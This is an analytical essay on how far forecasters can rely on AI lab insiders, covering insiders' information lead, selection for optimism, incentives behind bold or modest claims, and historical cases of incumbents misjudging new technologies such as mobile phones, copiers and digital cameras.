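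Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude research model found the core algorithm without human input on October 16. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation, and the company posted the paper on October 27, 11 days after the discovery. The public had already heard of such a result, because OpenAI announced its own refutation of the exponential time hypothesis on October 26 (Popular AI, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, 2026). OpenAI's result also came from an internal system.

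Some people at Anthropic knew ten days before the public that an AI had overturned a central assumption of the field. An outsider forecasting AI's mathematical abilities during those ten days would have relied on outdated evidence. But the lead was short, probably partly because of competition. A lab that suspects a rival is close to the same result gains little by waiting to announce it.

A drawback of early access is that insiders see results before publication exposes them to more scrutiny. On October 6, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. A day later it withdrew three of the manuscripts, because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. An employee who had seen the collection in September would have known about the results early, including three that did not hold up.

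Any average of delays as different as eleven days and ten months would mislead. If a lab has hidden a training method for three years and is still hiding it, the method has no publication date and its delay can't be calculated, so the true delays may be longer than the known ones. On the other hand, people remember GPT-4 and o1 because they mattered so much, and nobody keeps a list of the dull things that labs knew early.

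### What an insider can pass on

Buck's figure of 2.5 months is the benefit of working at a lab, and someone who only talks to employees gets less. The researchers Buck knows through AI safety work usually share only what their employers would approve of, though others occasionally let slip something that sounds like an important secret. Employees mostly hold back commercially sensitive information. Unreleased models and better training methods are among the most sensitive, so employees are freest to discuss what matters least for a capability forecast.

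The best argument for listening to insiders' predictions may be that they can convey some confidential knowledge. An employee who has seen a new method work can say "I expect this by next summer" without explaining why. But a colleague who has seen nothing special and simply feels optimistic can say the same thing.

Official statements leave things out as well. Anthropic's public report of August 2026 put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two, which was more definite than the private version. According to Brinsa, the private central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low. A reader who relied on the August report had a less complete account than an employee with the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models that Anthropic had on July 15. METR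 agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. It published that judgment on November 5, 113 days later.

In this instance, executives gave a signal before outside evidence was available. In an essay on September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models. His first concern was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported a similar call that month from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. METR published its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before 54 days after Amodei's essay, so someone who believed Amodei in September would have been ahead of the outside evidence. This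 single success is little evidence of how often such warnings are right.

Outside evaluators with access to a lab can pass on part of what its employees know. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) called METR's findings significant because most details about the technology have come from the AI companies. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and that its estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks.

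Some of that uncertainty would remain even with perfect access. METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret it. Those researchers had seen everything METR had, and presumably more, but could not say with confidence how fast their company was moving.

### When the head start would grow

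Buck expects the information advantage to shrink in the short term, because competition now keeps leading labs from holding back a finished model for seven months. This would change if one lab pulled well ahead, for instance because its own AI sped up its research. With no rival close behind, it would have less reason to release its best models and could keep them for internal work. Outsiders would then be testing products that increasingly lagged behind the systems doing the research, and trends fitted to public models would not reflect the acceleration. October's proofs came from internal models that outsiders could not use, so some such gap already exists, but both labs published their results.

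Outsiders could also learn less from the products that labs do release. When a company sells a finished research assistant or coding tool rather than direct access to a model, users have a harder time working out what the underlying model is doing. Buck points out that labs have a motive to make this shift because these products earn higher margins.

A delay of the same length would also matter more if progress sped up. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, by Emberson for Epoch AI, estimates how fast OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was growing, valued at list prices. At that rate, use grows more than fivefold in 2.5 months. A forecaster with figures from one season earlier would have badly underestimated how much of the work OpenAI was handing to agents, although use is not the same as capability and cannot keep doubling monthly for long.

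Disclosure could offset some of this. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. California's SB-53 already requires companies to report every three months on the risks from models they use internally. But those reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and three months is longer than the head start Buck estimated.

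## The case for discounting insiders: selection, incentives and optimism

Insiders see new systems early, but they are not a random sample of informed people. They chose to work on AI, and someone who thinks human-level AI is a century away has less reason to do so than someone who expects it in fifteen years. A lab's staff can therefore lean towards early dates even if they are all sincere and money has no effect on what they say.

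### How selection shifts an average

According to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, a person's view of AI timelines depends partly on what they know and partly on other things, such as general optimism or their understanding of technological history. Optimists are more likely to enter the field, so its members probably expect AI sooner than random people with the same knowledge would. AI Impacts expects the effect to be stronger among researchers who work specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a very wide range of tasks, because optimism also draws people into that specialty.

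An invented example shows how large the shift can be. In a group of 500 people, 100 expect human-level AI in 10 years, 100 in 20 years, and so on up to 50. Half of the most optimistic group join the field, but only a tenth of the most pessimistic do. Those who join then choose whether to work at a frontier lab, and members of each group are as likely to choose a lab as they were to join the field.

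| Expected wait | People | Join the field | Go on to a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| 20 years | 100 | 40 | 16 |
| 30 years | 100 | 30 | 9 |
| 40 years | 100 | 20 | 4 |
| 50 years | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Average wait | 30 years | 23 years | 19 years |

Although nobody in this example changed their mind, lied or reasoned badly, the field's average is almost seven years earlier than the population's, and the lab's is eleven years earlier. A reporter who interviewed all 55 lab employees would measure the lab's average exactly but learn nothing about how far it had shifted from the population's.

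The example also shows why the gap between insiders and outsiders overstates the insiders' bias. The 350 people who stayed out of the field expect to wait 33 years on average, 9.5 years longer than those who joined. But if the population's average is the right benchmark, the forecasts of those who joined are only 6.7 years too early, and the rest of the gap arises because the forecasts of those who stayed out are too late. In general, if a share p of the population joins, the bias among those who join is (1 − p) times the gap. When the field is a tiny part of the population, nearly all of the gap is the insiders' bias.

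### An upper limit of about two decades

AI Impacts estimated the size of the selection effect from public predictions that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, had collected. For each prediction, it worked out the first year by which the person seemed to think human-level AI was more likely than not. *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives the median years for predictions made since 2000: 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else. AI Impacts concluded that selection accounts for at most about two decades of difference between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and at most several more decades between AI researchers and other people.

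These are upper limits because other things could explain the gaps, including real expertise and wishful thinking. They also rest on only 13 statements from AGI researchers since 2000, 16 from other AI researchers, and six each from futurists and others. Grace (2015) acknowledges in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* that a colleague sorted the people into groups from personal knowledge and some Googling. By contrast, a survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute found little difference between computer scientists' answers and those of other academics.

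Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't justify adding twenty years to a lab's prediction for 2028. The gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers was only about five years among the most optimistic members of each group, and grew to sixty or more among the least optimistic. Personal outlook also has much less room to affect a two-year forecast than a forecast of human-level AI. AI Impacts points out that the bias enters only through personal judgment. An Anthropic engineer and a sceptical professor who fit the same curve to METR's time horizons will get the same date, although they may disagree about whether to trust the curve.

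Selection continues after people join the field. Grace notes that people who volunteer public predictions have shorter timelines than people surveyed more randomly. Surveys can reduce this second skew by asking people who would not otherwise have spoken up, as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) does with a very large group of published researchers. But everyone in such a survey still chose a career in AI, so the first skew remains.

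### What happened in other fields

Other technologies offer evidence on whether the people closest to a project tend to be too hopeful. Tichy's *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (working paper 2002, journal article 2004) used two large technology surveys, from Germany in 1993 and Austria in 1998. Both were Delphi studies, in which a panel of experts answers the same questions in several rounds and sees a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Panellists rated their own knowledge of each topic.

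Tichy found that the more people said they knew, the more optimistic they were. Among those who rated their knowledge highest, people working in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration. Tichy attributed the optimism to experts' involvement in the work and to their underestimating how hard it is to put a technology into practice and get people to use it. Tichy still found self-ratings a reasonable way to choose a panel, but recommended mixing self-declared experts with less specialised people from different kinds of employer.

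The optimism was greatest for organisational changes and for the least pioneering innovations, so it may affect forecasts of how quickly companies adopt AI more than forecasts of what the next model can do. Business experts were also especially optimistic about the potential for leadership in commercialising a technology. A lab employee with the same tendency could get the date right and still make an origin error by assuming that their own side will get there first. However, Tichy was writing only four years after the Austrian survey, too early to check most long-range predictions against events. The finding is mainly that insiders were more optimistic than their colleagues, who could have been too gloomy.

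Predictions about cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells, can be checked against what happened. *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*, Dullaghan's review for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, covers 273 of them. Most came from a *Mother Jones* collection, largely of statements by cultured-meat companies. By the time of the review, 84 predictions had resolved, and 75 of those were wrong. Of the 65 about when cultured meat would reach the market, 56 were wrong, and all of these gave too early a date.

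Some of the nine successes were unimpressive. In three, the speaker had said a product was "at least" some number of years away, which no delay could prove wrong. In another, the company Eat Just announced that it would sell a chicken nugget that same week, and it did so at a loss in a Singapore restaurant in December 2020. No prediction made more than seven years ahead had come true. Dullaghan's January 2022 update raised the count of wrong predictions about market arrival to 80 out of 90, and all 80 were again too early.

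This is a terrible record, but the count probably makes it look somewhat worse than it was. Dullaghan did not sample systematically, and many predictions were too vague to score with confidence. A prediction that a particular company would sell steak by 2030 could not yet have failed, so predictions with near dates were more likely to count as misses. One commenter on the update suggested that the pandemic may have delayed some products due in 2020 or later. Another quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who suspected that pessimists rarely make predictions at all, because they think a technology is impossible or irrelevant, or are too unsure of their long timescales. If so, most recorded predictions would come from optimists even if most people in the field were realistic.

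Asking people with no stake instead can make forecasts too pessimistic. Rethink Priorities later published forecasts of limited cultured-meat production through 2050. Manheim (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050"*, found the method sound but the framing misleadingly pessimistic, given falling input costs and a growing luxury market. AI forecasters should also be able to tell sooner than cultured-meat forecasters whether progress has stalled, because frontier labs release new models every few months, whereas a cultured-meat company could promise a first product for a decade without selling anything.

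### Rewards for bold claims and for modest ones

Insiders' public statements can also differ from their beliefs. Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market in November 2026, according to Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, and it now faces shareholder pressure to turn its technology into profit. Three months earlier, Constantin (2026) observed in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* that the price its backers hoped for depended almost entirely on what the technology would do in future. A company in that position benefits from predictions of rapid progress, at least until the predicted dates pass.

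Bold claims also help with hiring, because researchers would rather join a lab that seems close to success. They bring influence too, since a minister will make time for someone who says AI will transform the economy in three years but may not for someone who says thirty. This applies to warnings as much as to promises. Huamani describes the case of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Coxon was clearly not trying to raise Anthropic's value, but a warning like this usually assumes AI will soon be very powerful, and people who leave a lab went through the same selection as those who stay.

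Other pressures favour understatement. A lab that accurately predicts a jump in capability may reveal to competitors that a new method works. It may also give a court evidence that it knew about a danger, or persuade legislators to act before its next release. Anthropic's August report was more modest in its public version than in its private one, which is consistent with these pressures but doesn't establish the motive. Liability can also encourage overstatement, as with the long lists of risks in share filings.

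Public opinion is another reason for restraint. Amodei (2024) wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that Anthropic had said little about the benefits of powerful AI because AI companies that dwell on benefits can sound like propagandists, and because leaders who talk about the future like prophets are off-putting. The essay also argues that most people underestimate both the benefits and the risks. Talking about risks can draw criticism too. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei disagreed with a critic who blamed such talk for turning the public against AI, and that he instead blamed a general crisis of trust.

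These pressures don't affect every executive equally. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) analysed 14 texts that AI executives published between 2017 and 2025, coding individual sentences for excessive faith in technology. The texts varied widely, and those published after ChatGPT's release were more polarised and, on the whole, more inclined to present technology as the answer to social problems. This shift is consistent with a growing reward for bold claims, but the sample is small, and faith in technology doesn't necessarily lead executives to forecast early dates for AI capabilities.

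Because the pressures conflict, a fixed correction can make a forecast worse. Suppose an executive privately expects some capability in four years, but tells investors three and a legislative committee six. Adding a year to every insider's date would correct the first statement to four years but turn the second into seven, which is further from the executive's real view. Knowing the audience helps, and comparing the same person's statements to different audiences helps more, since a change in the message may show the direction of the speaker's bias.

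### The promise to end cancer

In an August 2026 post on X, Amodei called the line that AI will cure cancer "more a cliché than it is inspiring", said that most people think it deceptive, and conceded that AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises. On November 10, Anthropic began marketing its shares with a video in which Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". Constantin (2026) reported in *Can AI cure cancer?* that Germany's former health minister, Karl Lauterbach, called this impossible, and that doctors and a biotech executive also objected.

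*Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026) collects more objections. Marcus chose replies that agreed, so they are not a survey of scientific opinion, but several come from people who are enthusiastic about AI. The cardiologist Eric Topol wrote that curing all these diseases in ten years was impossible, though he considers himself a superfan of Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, according to The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets*. Dave Ricks, who runs the drug company Eli Lilly, thought it unlikely and expected steady, incremental progress. He had said much the same before the share offering. In March, Angelo (2026) quoted him describing humanity as "like a toddler in the language of biology".

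Their main argument is that testing drugs takes a long time. According to one of the posts that Marcus reproduces, the 20 most recently approved drugs took a median of 10 years, and a mean of 14, to get from the first test in humans to approval by the US regulator. At that pace, a typical drug would need to be in human trials already to reach patients by late 2036. Even then, approving a treatment falls far short of ending a disease. Better AI might find promising drugs sooner, but doctors would still have to wait to see whether patients live longer. Transformer, a publication about AI, made a second argument, that much of the information scientists need about cancer does not exist yet and that they can collect it only as fast as people age.

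The labs have a reasonable case too. Anthropic's founders were more careful in their letter to investors, where they wrote of "potentially" curing diseases and of bringing cures within reach. They also gave present-day examples, such as cutting the time it takes to write clinical trial reports from months to minutes, though this speeds up the paperwork rather than the trial. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out that Amodei's 2024 essay made its medical timeline conditional on powerful AI arriving first, and set different goals for the four diseases. The sentence that circulated in November left out both qualifications. Altman's Senate remark about cancer was also bolder than the longer version, but this time the insider shortened the claim himself. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in curing disease. CBS News' *Anthropic is betting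 AI can help conquer disease* reports that the company promotes its Claude Science product for drug discovery, which experts say could be lucrative.

Most of this dispute is not about capability forecasts. Topol and Ricks could accept every date in Anthropic's roadmap and still reject the promise, because they doubt that any amount of intelligence can shorten the trials enough. If Amodei is wrong, it will most likely be for the reason Tichy identified, that experts underestimate the work between an invention and its use. That would justify discounting lab leaders' claims about medicine heavily, but their claims about software much less. Insiders have also made medical predictions that are more directly about capability. Marcus, in *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame*, recalls that in 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton thought it obvious that AI would outperform radiologists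 within five years. But one memorable prediction can't show how often insiders are wrong.

### Selected for optimism, but perhaps right

The main reply to the case for discounting is that a group can be selected for optimism and still be right. In the worked example, the field expected human-level AI in 23 years on average, and the population expected it in 30. If it arrives after 15 years, both groups were too pessimistic, but the field was closer. The field's average is more accurate than the population's whenever the true wait is under about 27 years, and how people came to join the field does not determine how long the wait is.

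Grace considered three explanations for why AGI researchers predicted early dates for human-level AI. They may have underestimated the difficulty of their own projects, as people generally do. They may have entered the specialty because they were already optimistic. Or they may have been close enough to the work to see that human-level AI really was coming soon. Grace thought selection almost certainly played some part, but found that all three explanations would produce similar graphs and roughly fit the data. In the predictions Grace studied, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for their colleagues. The 2033 date looked very early by comparison, but it looks much less so after the progress of 2026, and forecasters such as Patel expect AI to match the best experts even sooner.

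The explanations also call for different corrections. If insiders habitually underestimate how long their own projects will take, a forecaster should multiply their estimates, so that two years becomes three or four. If they know something that others don't, the forecaster should leave their dates alone. Forecasters can only work out how much to adjust, and in which direction, from a record of past predictions. Dullaghan's count justifies a large discount for cultured-meat companies because 56 of 65 predictions were too optimistic. For lab insiders, the equivalent would be a count of dated predictions about AI capabilities, scored against what happened and against outsiders' answers to the same questions at the same time.

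## The case that insiders overlook rivals: evidence from older technologies

Optimism mainly affects the date in a forecast. People at a leading company may also be wrong about where the next advance will come from, because they spend most of their time on their own customers and methods and the competitors they already know. A forecaster who relies on them would overlook the same things, and interviewing more of them would not help. The frontier labs have led their field for only a few years, so the longest record of this problem comes from companies that sold telephones, cameras, copiers and computers.

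### How success can narrow a firm's attention

Chandy and Tellis (2000), in *The Incumbent's Curse?*, review reasons incumbents might be slow to introduce radically new products. An incumbent earns money from its existing product, which a new one would put at risk, while a newcomer has no such income to lose. The incumbent also has settled routines for making and improving what it already sells. Finally, it has what organisational theorists call filters, habits of attention that screen out whatever has little to do with the firm's present tasks. A manager hears quickly about a large customer's complaint but may never hear about an odd prototype from a firm with no customers.

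Of these, only the filters directly make a forecast worse. A company that has good reason to hold back a new technology, or that cannot produce it, may still predict quite accurately that somebody else will sell it.

The US National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) distinguishes ignorance from risk and uncertainty. Under risk, forecasters think they know the probabilities of the possible outcomes. Under uncertainty, they know the outcomes but not the probabilities, and under ignorance they don't know the outcomes either. Ignorance is open when people know what they are missing, and closed when they are unwilling or unable to consider that some outcomes are unknown to them.

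The difference matters to anyone who uses insiders as sources. If a lab employee says "I have no idea what the Chinese developers are working on", the forecaster knows to ask somebody else. An employee who assumes that no other developer matters gives no such warning, and may sound as confident as one who has checked.

The committee thought opening a forecast to outside opinion could partly counter closed ignorance. It recommended including participants from many countries and fields, regular third-party audits, and role-playing exercises to represent missing viewpoints. It also warned against merging these views into a consensus. If one panellist in fifty names an obscure firm as the likely source of a breakthrough, the median answer will not include that firm.

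This is sensible advice, but Tellis, whom the committee quotes as its main authority on incumbents, describes a somewhat different problem. He blamed the disruption of leading firms on their "lack of vision of the mass market" and their unwillingness to redirect resources towards it. A firm can have both failings and still know that a new technology exists.

### 900,000 mobile phones

The best-known forecast of this kind concerns mobile phones. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* gives the usual version, in which the telephone company AT&T hired the consultancy McKinsey, which projected in 1980 that the United States would have 900,000 mobile subscribers by 2000. The actual number was 109 million, about 120 times as many.

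The story is famous, but its source is uncertain and accounts differ. The online newsletter So What? presents the 900,000 as a worldwide forecast. *McCaw/AT&T History*, a company history, attributes the figure to an AT&T filing with the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator. A web search turned up neither the McKinsey study nor the filing. The figure probably came from AT&T or its advisers, since the accounts agree on that, but the details are unreliable.

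If the forecast was for the United States, it failed long before 2000. American mobile networks launched commercially in October 1983 and reached a million subscribers less than four years later, according to the trade publication RCR Wireless. The consultancy Arthur D. Little (1992) counted 7.5 million in 1991.

The newsletter So What? says that McKinsey pointed to bulky handsets, poor batteries, patchy coverage and high costs. It is a weak source, but this explanation is plausible. All four were real drawbacks of phones in 1980, and engineers had twenty years to reduce them. If it is right, the forecasters judged the existing phones correctly but wrongly assumed that phones would stay much the same.

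AT&T knew about the technology, since its own engineers at Bell Laboratories had come up with cellular service in 1947. It also didn't underestimate every new product. IT History Society's *The future of computers ain't what it used to be* reports that AT&T greatly overestimated the demand for Picturephone, its video telephone. Anyone who lowered AT&T's mobile phone forecast because of that mistake would have made the forecast even less accurate.

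Craig McCaw, an outsider who took the 900,000 figure seriously, profited from it the most. He ran a regional cable television company with annual revenue of about $5 million. According to the company history, he came across AT&T's projections in 1981, found them attractive and began applying for mobile licences, which then cost about $4.50 per person in the area they covered. He later used AT&T's data to project cash flows for bankers, who accepted the licences as collateral. By 1989 his company was paying $350 per person to acquire another licence holder, and in 1994 it merged with AT&T in a deal worth $11.5 billion.

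McCaw therefore relied on an insider source that was far too pessimistic, and did extremely well. McCaw learned from the filing that the country's largest telephone company expected a real market, without having to accept the company's estimate of its size.

### A million copiers

Vinokurova and Kapoor (2025), in *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise*, describe how managers at Kodak and 3M in the 1950s saw the future of office copying. Both companies sold machines that used specially coated paper. Kodak's Verifax took a lot of manual effort, and its chemicals stained clothing. Copies from 3M's machines faded.

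Paul Barbee, who managed the Kodak division responsible for copiers, expected the world eventually to have a million copiers. He extrapolated from Kodak's own offices, which used one Verifax copier for every 100 employees, or for every ten typewriters. Bert Cross, his counterpart at 3M, expected the world to reach a million by 1965, along with $500 million a year in sales of paper and supplies, up from about $125 million in 1957.

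In 1959, Xerox introduced the 914, which copied onto plain paper at the touch of a button. It was as big as a desk and would have cost $30,000, so Xerox leased it and charged by the copy. An average machine brought in enough in its first year to cover all its costs. Xerox eventually leased more than 200,000 of them, and by 1977 the copier market was worth about $5 billion in the United States and about the same in the rest of the world.

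Cross's forecast could have been roughly right about the number of machines and still have misled anyone who acted on it, such as an investor who bought shares in the makers of coated paper. Both managers made an origin error by taking the existing method and its suppliers for granted. Barbee's calculation was also limited to how many copiers an office wanted when copying was slow and messy, so it could not show how much people would copy once it was easy.

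Chandy and Tellis mention Chester Carlson, who invented dry copying, as a classic example of an inventor who met indifference from established companies. A forecaster who talked to inventors as well as copier manufacturers might have heard about the method before 1959.

### Analysts who ignored digital cameras

Stock analysts, who advise investors on companies' shares, get part of their information from the companies' managers. *Securities Analysts and Incumbent Response to Radical Technological Change* (Benner, 2010) lists analysts' notes titled "Bullish meeting with management", about Kodak, and "Update following company visit", about the telephone company BellSouth. Analysts are therefore a fair test of what happens when outsiders follow an industry largely through its leading firms.

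INFORMS's *Securities Analysts’ Reports Slow Adoption of New Technology* (2010) summarises what Benner found. For photography, Benner read 814 reports on Kodak and Polaroid that analysts at five financial firms wrote between 1990 and 2001, the year Polaroid declared bankruptcy. Between 1990 and 1996, the analysts mentioned Kodak's Photo CD, which put film pictures on a disc, 38 times and its Advanced Photo System, another film-based hybrid, 144 times. They never mentioned Kodak's new digital camera, the DCS 100. A press search for the same years found 493 articles about Kodak's new digital products.

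The pattern was similar for internet telephony. Benner examined 420 analyst reports on four regional American telephone companies from 2002 to 2005. The analysts referred almost 800 times to the companies' applications to offer long-distance service, but ignored the companies' own internet calling products despite hundreds of press articles. The earlier paper *Financial market reactions following technological discontinuities* (Benner, 2008) found that the new technologies also had little apparent influence on analysts' recommendations or share prices for several years.

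The analysts ignored products that the firms they covered were making and selling, so they cannot have picked up this blind spot from the firms' managers. Benner suggests that analysts may have kept focusing on the old technology until the change affected profits, or that they could not value the new one with their usual models.

The analysts also had a narrower task than a technology forecaster, since they had to say only whether to buy a share. Kodak's film sales did not start to decline until 2001, so leaving the DCS 100 out of a 1992 report may have done little harm to a one-year recommendation, though it would have made a ten-year forecast badly wrong. Even so, Benner found that the analysts' optimism about film products was not generally associated with successful outcomes.

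### What Kodak expected

*Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2022) reports that Kodak's internal forecasts had digital technology replacing film in the 2000s as early as 1978. Kodak is nonetheless the standard example of a company that did not foresee change. In 1975, the Kodak engineer Steve Sasson had built the first portable digital camera, which took 10,000-pixel pictures. Worldwide sales of digital cameras reached a million a year in 1999, two years before film sales began to fall. A forecaster with access to Kodak's internal predictions would have had the right decade more than twenty years in advance.

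Vinokurova and Kapoor interviewed 23 people who had worked at Kodak. People who helped run a failed company have a reason to remember their own foresight, so the researchers checked the interviews against annual reports, technical papers and other archives. The records may still make Kodak look more farsighted than it was, because a large company produces many forecasts and the accurate ones attract attention later. But Kodak spent decades and a great deal of money developing digital photography, and led the market for digital cameras in the mid-2000s, so it is hard to argue that the company overlooked the technology.

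Kodak's public statements were less informative than its private forecasts. In the company's 1990 annual report, the new chief executive, Kay Whitmore, promoted Photo CD by saying that film images transferred to disc were better than those from the most advanced electronic cameras. This was probably true, but it could easily have led readers to think that film was safe for a long time. Outsiders had other sources by then. An article on CNN Money (1991) described Kodak and Polaroid as being in "a desperate race against electronics manufacturers". It also noted that Sony's Mavica, an electronic still camera from 1984, had flopped, which helps explain why the timing was hard to judge.

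Kodak's managers had mixed feelings about their own research. When Sasson's supervisor asked in the late 1970s whether work on the digital camera should continue, the head of the division replied, "Yes, and I hope you will fail." Someone who feels that way may develop a technology reluctantly but can still be a good source on it.

Vinokurova and Kapoor attribute Kodak's ruin largely to business problems. Customers did not want digital cameras for many years, and when they did, so many competitors entered the market that hardly any company could make a lasting profit. Kodak had also taken on expensive debt to buy a drug company. These problems would not have made its predictions about cameras less accurate.

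### How often outsiders got there first

People remember Kodak and Xerox because the stories are dramatic, so a forecaster can't use them to estimate how common such upsets are. Chandy and Tellis tried to measure this with a more systematic sample. They took 49 categories of consumer durables and office products that each sold more than a million units in 1994, and looked up the most significant innovations in each category since 1850. Three experts rated every innovation on two nine-point scales, one for how different its core technology was from the previous generation's, and the other for how much more it offered customers. Chandy and Tellis found reliable data for 64 innovations, and classified the 53 that scored at least 5 on both scales as radical.

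They defined an incumbent as any firm that was making or selling the previous generation of products when the new one appeared. By this definition, incumbents were the first to sell 47% of the radical innovations and newcomers 53%, a difference that could easily be chance. The overall figure hides a large change over time:

| First to sell the innovation | Before the Second World War | After the Second World War |
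|---|---|---|
| Incumbents | 27% | 74% |
| Newcomers | 73% | 26% |

A forecaster who always bet on the incumbents would have been wrong about three quarters of the time before the war and about a quarter of the time after it. The percentages imply only about 23 innovations in the later period, so the true rate for that period could be quite different. Chandy and Tellis suggest that technology became more complex, which favoured firms with money and skilled staff, and that large companies became more inventive by splitting themselves into competing units.

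Frontier labs resemble the postwar incumbents in some respects, because training a leading model takes a lot of money and expertise. A method that needed much less computing power would remove part of that advantage. Determining whether AI has followed the same pattern requires evidence about where its own methods came from, not figures for cameras and copiers.

The study's definition of an incumbent also makes the result less reassuring than it looks. Hattori-Seiko of Japan, a dominant maker of mechanical watches, introduced the first analogue quartz watch in 1969, which counts as a success for incumbents. The large Swiss manufacturer Société Suisse pour l'Industrie Horlogère also made mechanical watches, but it did not introduce quartz models until late in their life cycle, when its market position had weakened considerably. A forecaster whose sources all worked for Swiss watchmakers would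 have been talking to incumbents, but not to the one that introduced quartz. Similarly, an AI breakthrough could come from an established developer and still surprise someone who had talked only to staff at other labs.

The sample also leaves out software, most industrial technology, and products that never sold in large numbers. It records who sold each product first rather than who expected it.

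### Testing the theory of disruption

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, made the most influential version of the argument in his 1997 book *The Innovator's Dilemma*. He argued that well-run companies fail because they listen to their customers and keep improving their products. They end up offering more than most people need, and ignore a rival whose product is worse by the usual standards but simpler and cheaper. The rival then improves its product until it takes over the main market.

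King and Baatartogtokh checked this account in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review), using 77 cases that Christensen and a co-author had given as examples. They surveyed and interviewed at least one expert on each case, and mentioned the theory only at the end of the conversation to avoid influencing the answers. The table shows how many cases remained after they removed those in which the experts doubted a given element.

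| Element of the theory | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents had been steadily improving their products | 53 | 69% |
| The products had come to exceed what customers needed | 17 | 22% |
| Incumbents were capable of responding | 47 | 61% |
| Incumbents floundered because of the newcomer | 48 | 62% |
| All four | 7 | 9% |

If the four elements were unrelated, between four and five of the 77 cases would have shown all of them by chance, but seven did. This is a poor result given that the people who proposed the theory picked the cases, and a neutral sample would presumably have done no better. The experts may have misjudged individual cases, but King and Baatartogtokh argue that a few random errors would not change the main findings.

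The 9% figure doesn't measure how often incumbents overlooked a threat. Most cases failed the test because the incumbents' products did not exceed customers' needs, which has little to do with what managers could foresee. Many experts did describe managers who overlooked or misunderstood a threat. King and Baatartogtokh conclude that the theory is useful as a warning about short-sightedness but doesn't predict what most companies will do. One disk drive expert made the same point about the manufacturer Seagate, which seems to have missed the value of smaller drives once but usually responded well.

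### Early forecasts about computers

Both of these studies are about what companies did. In a 2004 paper summarised by the IT History Society, Schnaars and Carvalho looked instead at predictions about the future of computers published between the mid-1940s and 1964, to see whether experts had mostly guessed too low or too high.

In the 1940s, experts failed to foresee how important computers would become. In the 1950s their expectations became wildly optimistic, and from about 1958 they were more realistic. The high forecasts would have looked foolish in most industries, but computer sales soared too.

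The usual example of the pessimistic period is Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, who supposedly said in 1943 that the world had a market for about five computers. Historians dispute that he said it, according to TechRadar's *7 tech predictions that were way off the mark*. Twenty years later Watson's son, who had far more evidence, saw no real limit to the industry's growth.

Schnaars and Carvalho studied published opinion in general, so their results do not isolate the views of computer companies. They do show that a fixed correction can become badly wrong over time. Someone who noticed in 1950 that experts had been too cautious, and doubled every forecast over the next few years, would have exaggerated predictions that were already extremely bold.

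### Not inventing, not noticing and undervaluing

Stories about fallen incumbents often conflate several failures. A company may fail to invent a technology, fail to notice it, or notice it but underestimate it. These failures have very different consequences for a forecaster who uses the company's staff as sources.

Failing to invent something is the least serious failure, because people can predict a product that they will not make themselves. It causes an origin error only if the forecaster assumes that the next advance must come from the firms with the best record. That assumption can be wrong even when those firms make no mistakes. In at least 30% of their cases, King and Baatartogtokh found something like a gold rush, in which new entrants outnumbered the existing companies. Suppose that five established firms and 200 start-ups are looking for the same breakthrough, and that each established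 firm is eight times as likely to find it as any one start-up. The established firms then have 40 chances against the start-ups' 200, so a start-up will win five times out of six, even though the five strongest candidates are all established firms.

Closed ignorance, the failure to notice something, does the most damage. Employees cannot pass on what they have never heard of, however honest and well informed they are about their own work. In one of King and Baatartogtokh's cases, managers who sold customer relationship management software overlooked the threat from Salesforce, a newcomer. Forecasters can remedy this by finding other sources, such as the rival's customers or researchers in the same field who work elsewhere. But clear examples are rarer than the argument would suggest. AT&T knew about mobile phones and Kodak knew about digital cameras decades before the public bought them.

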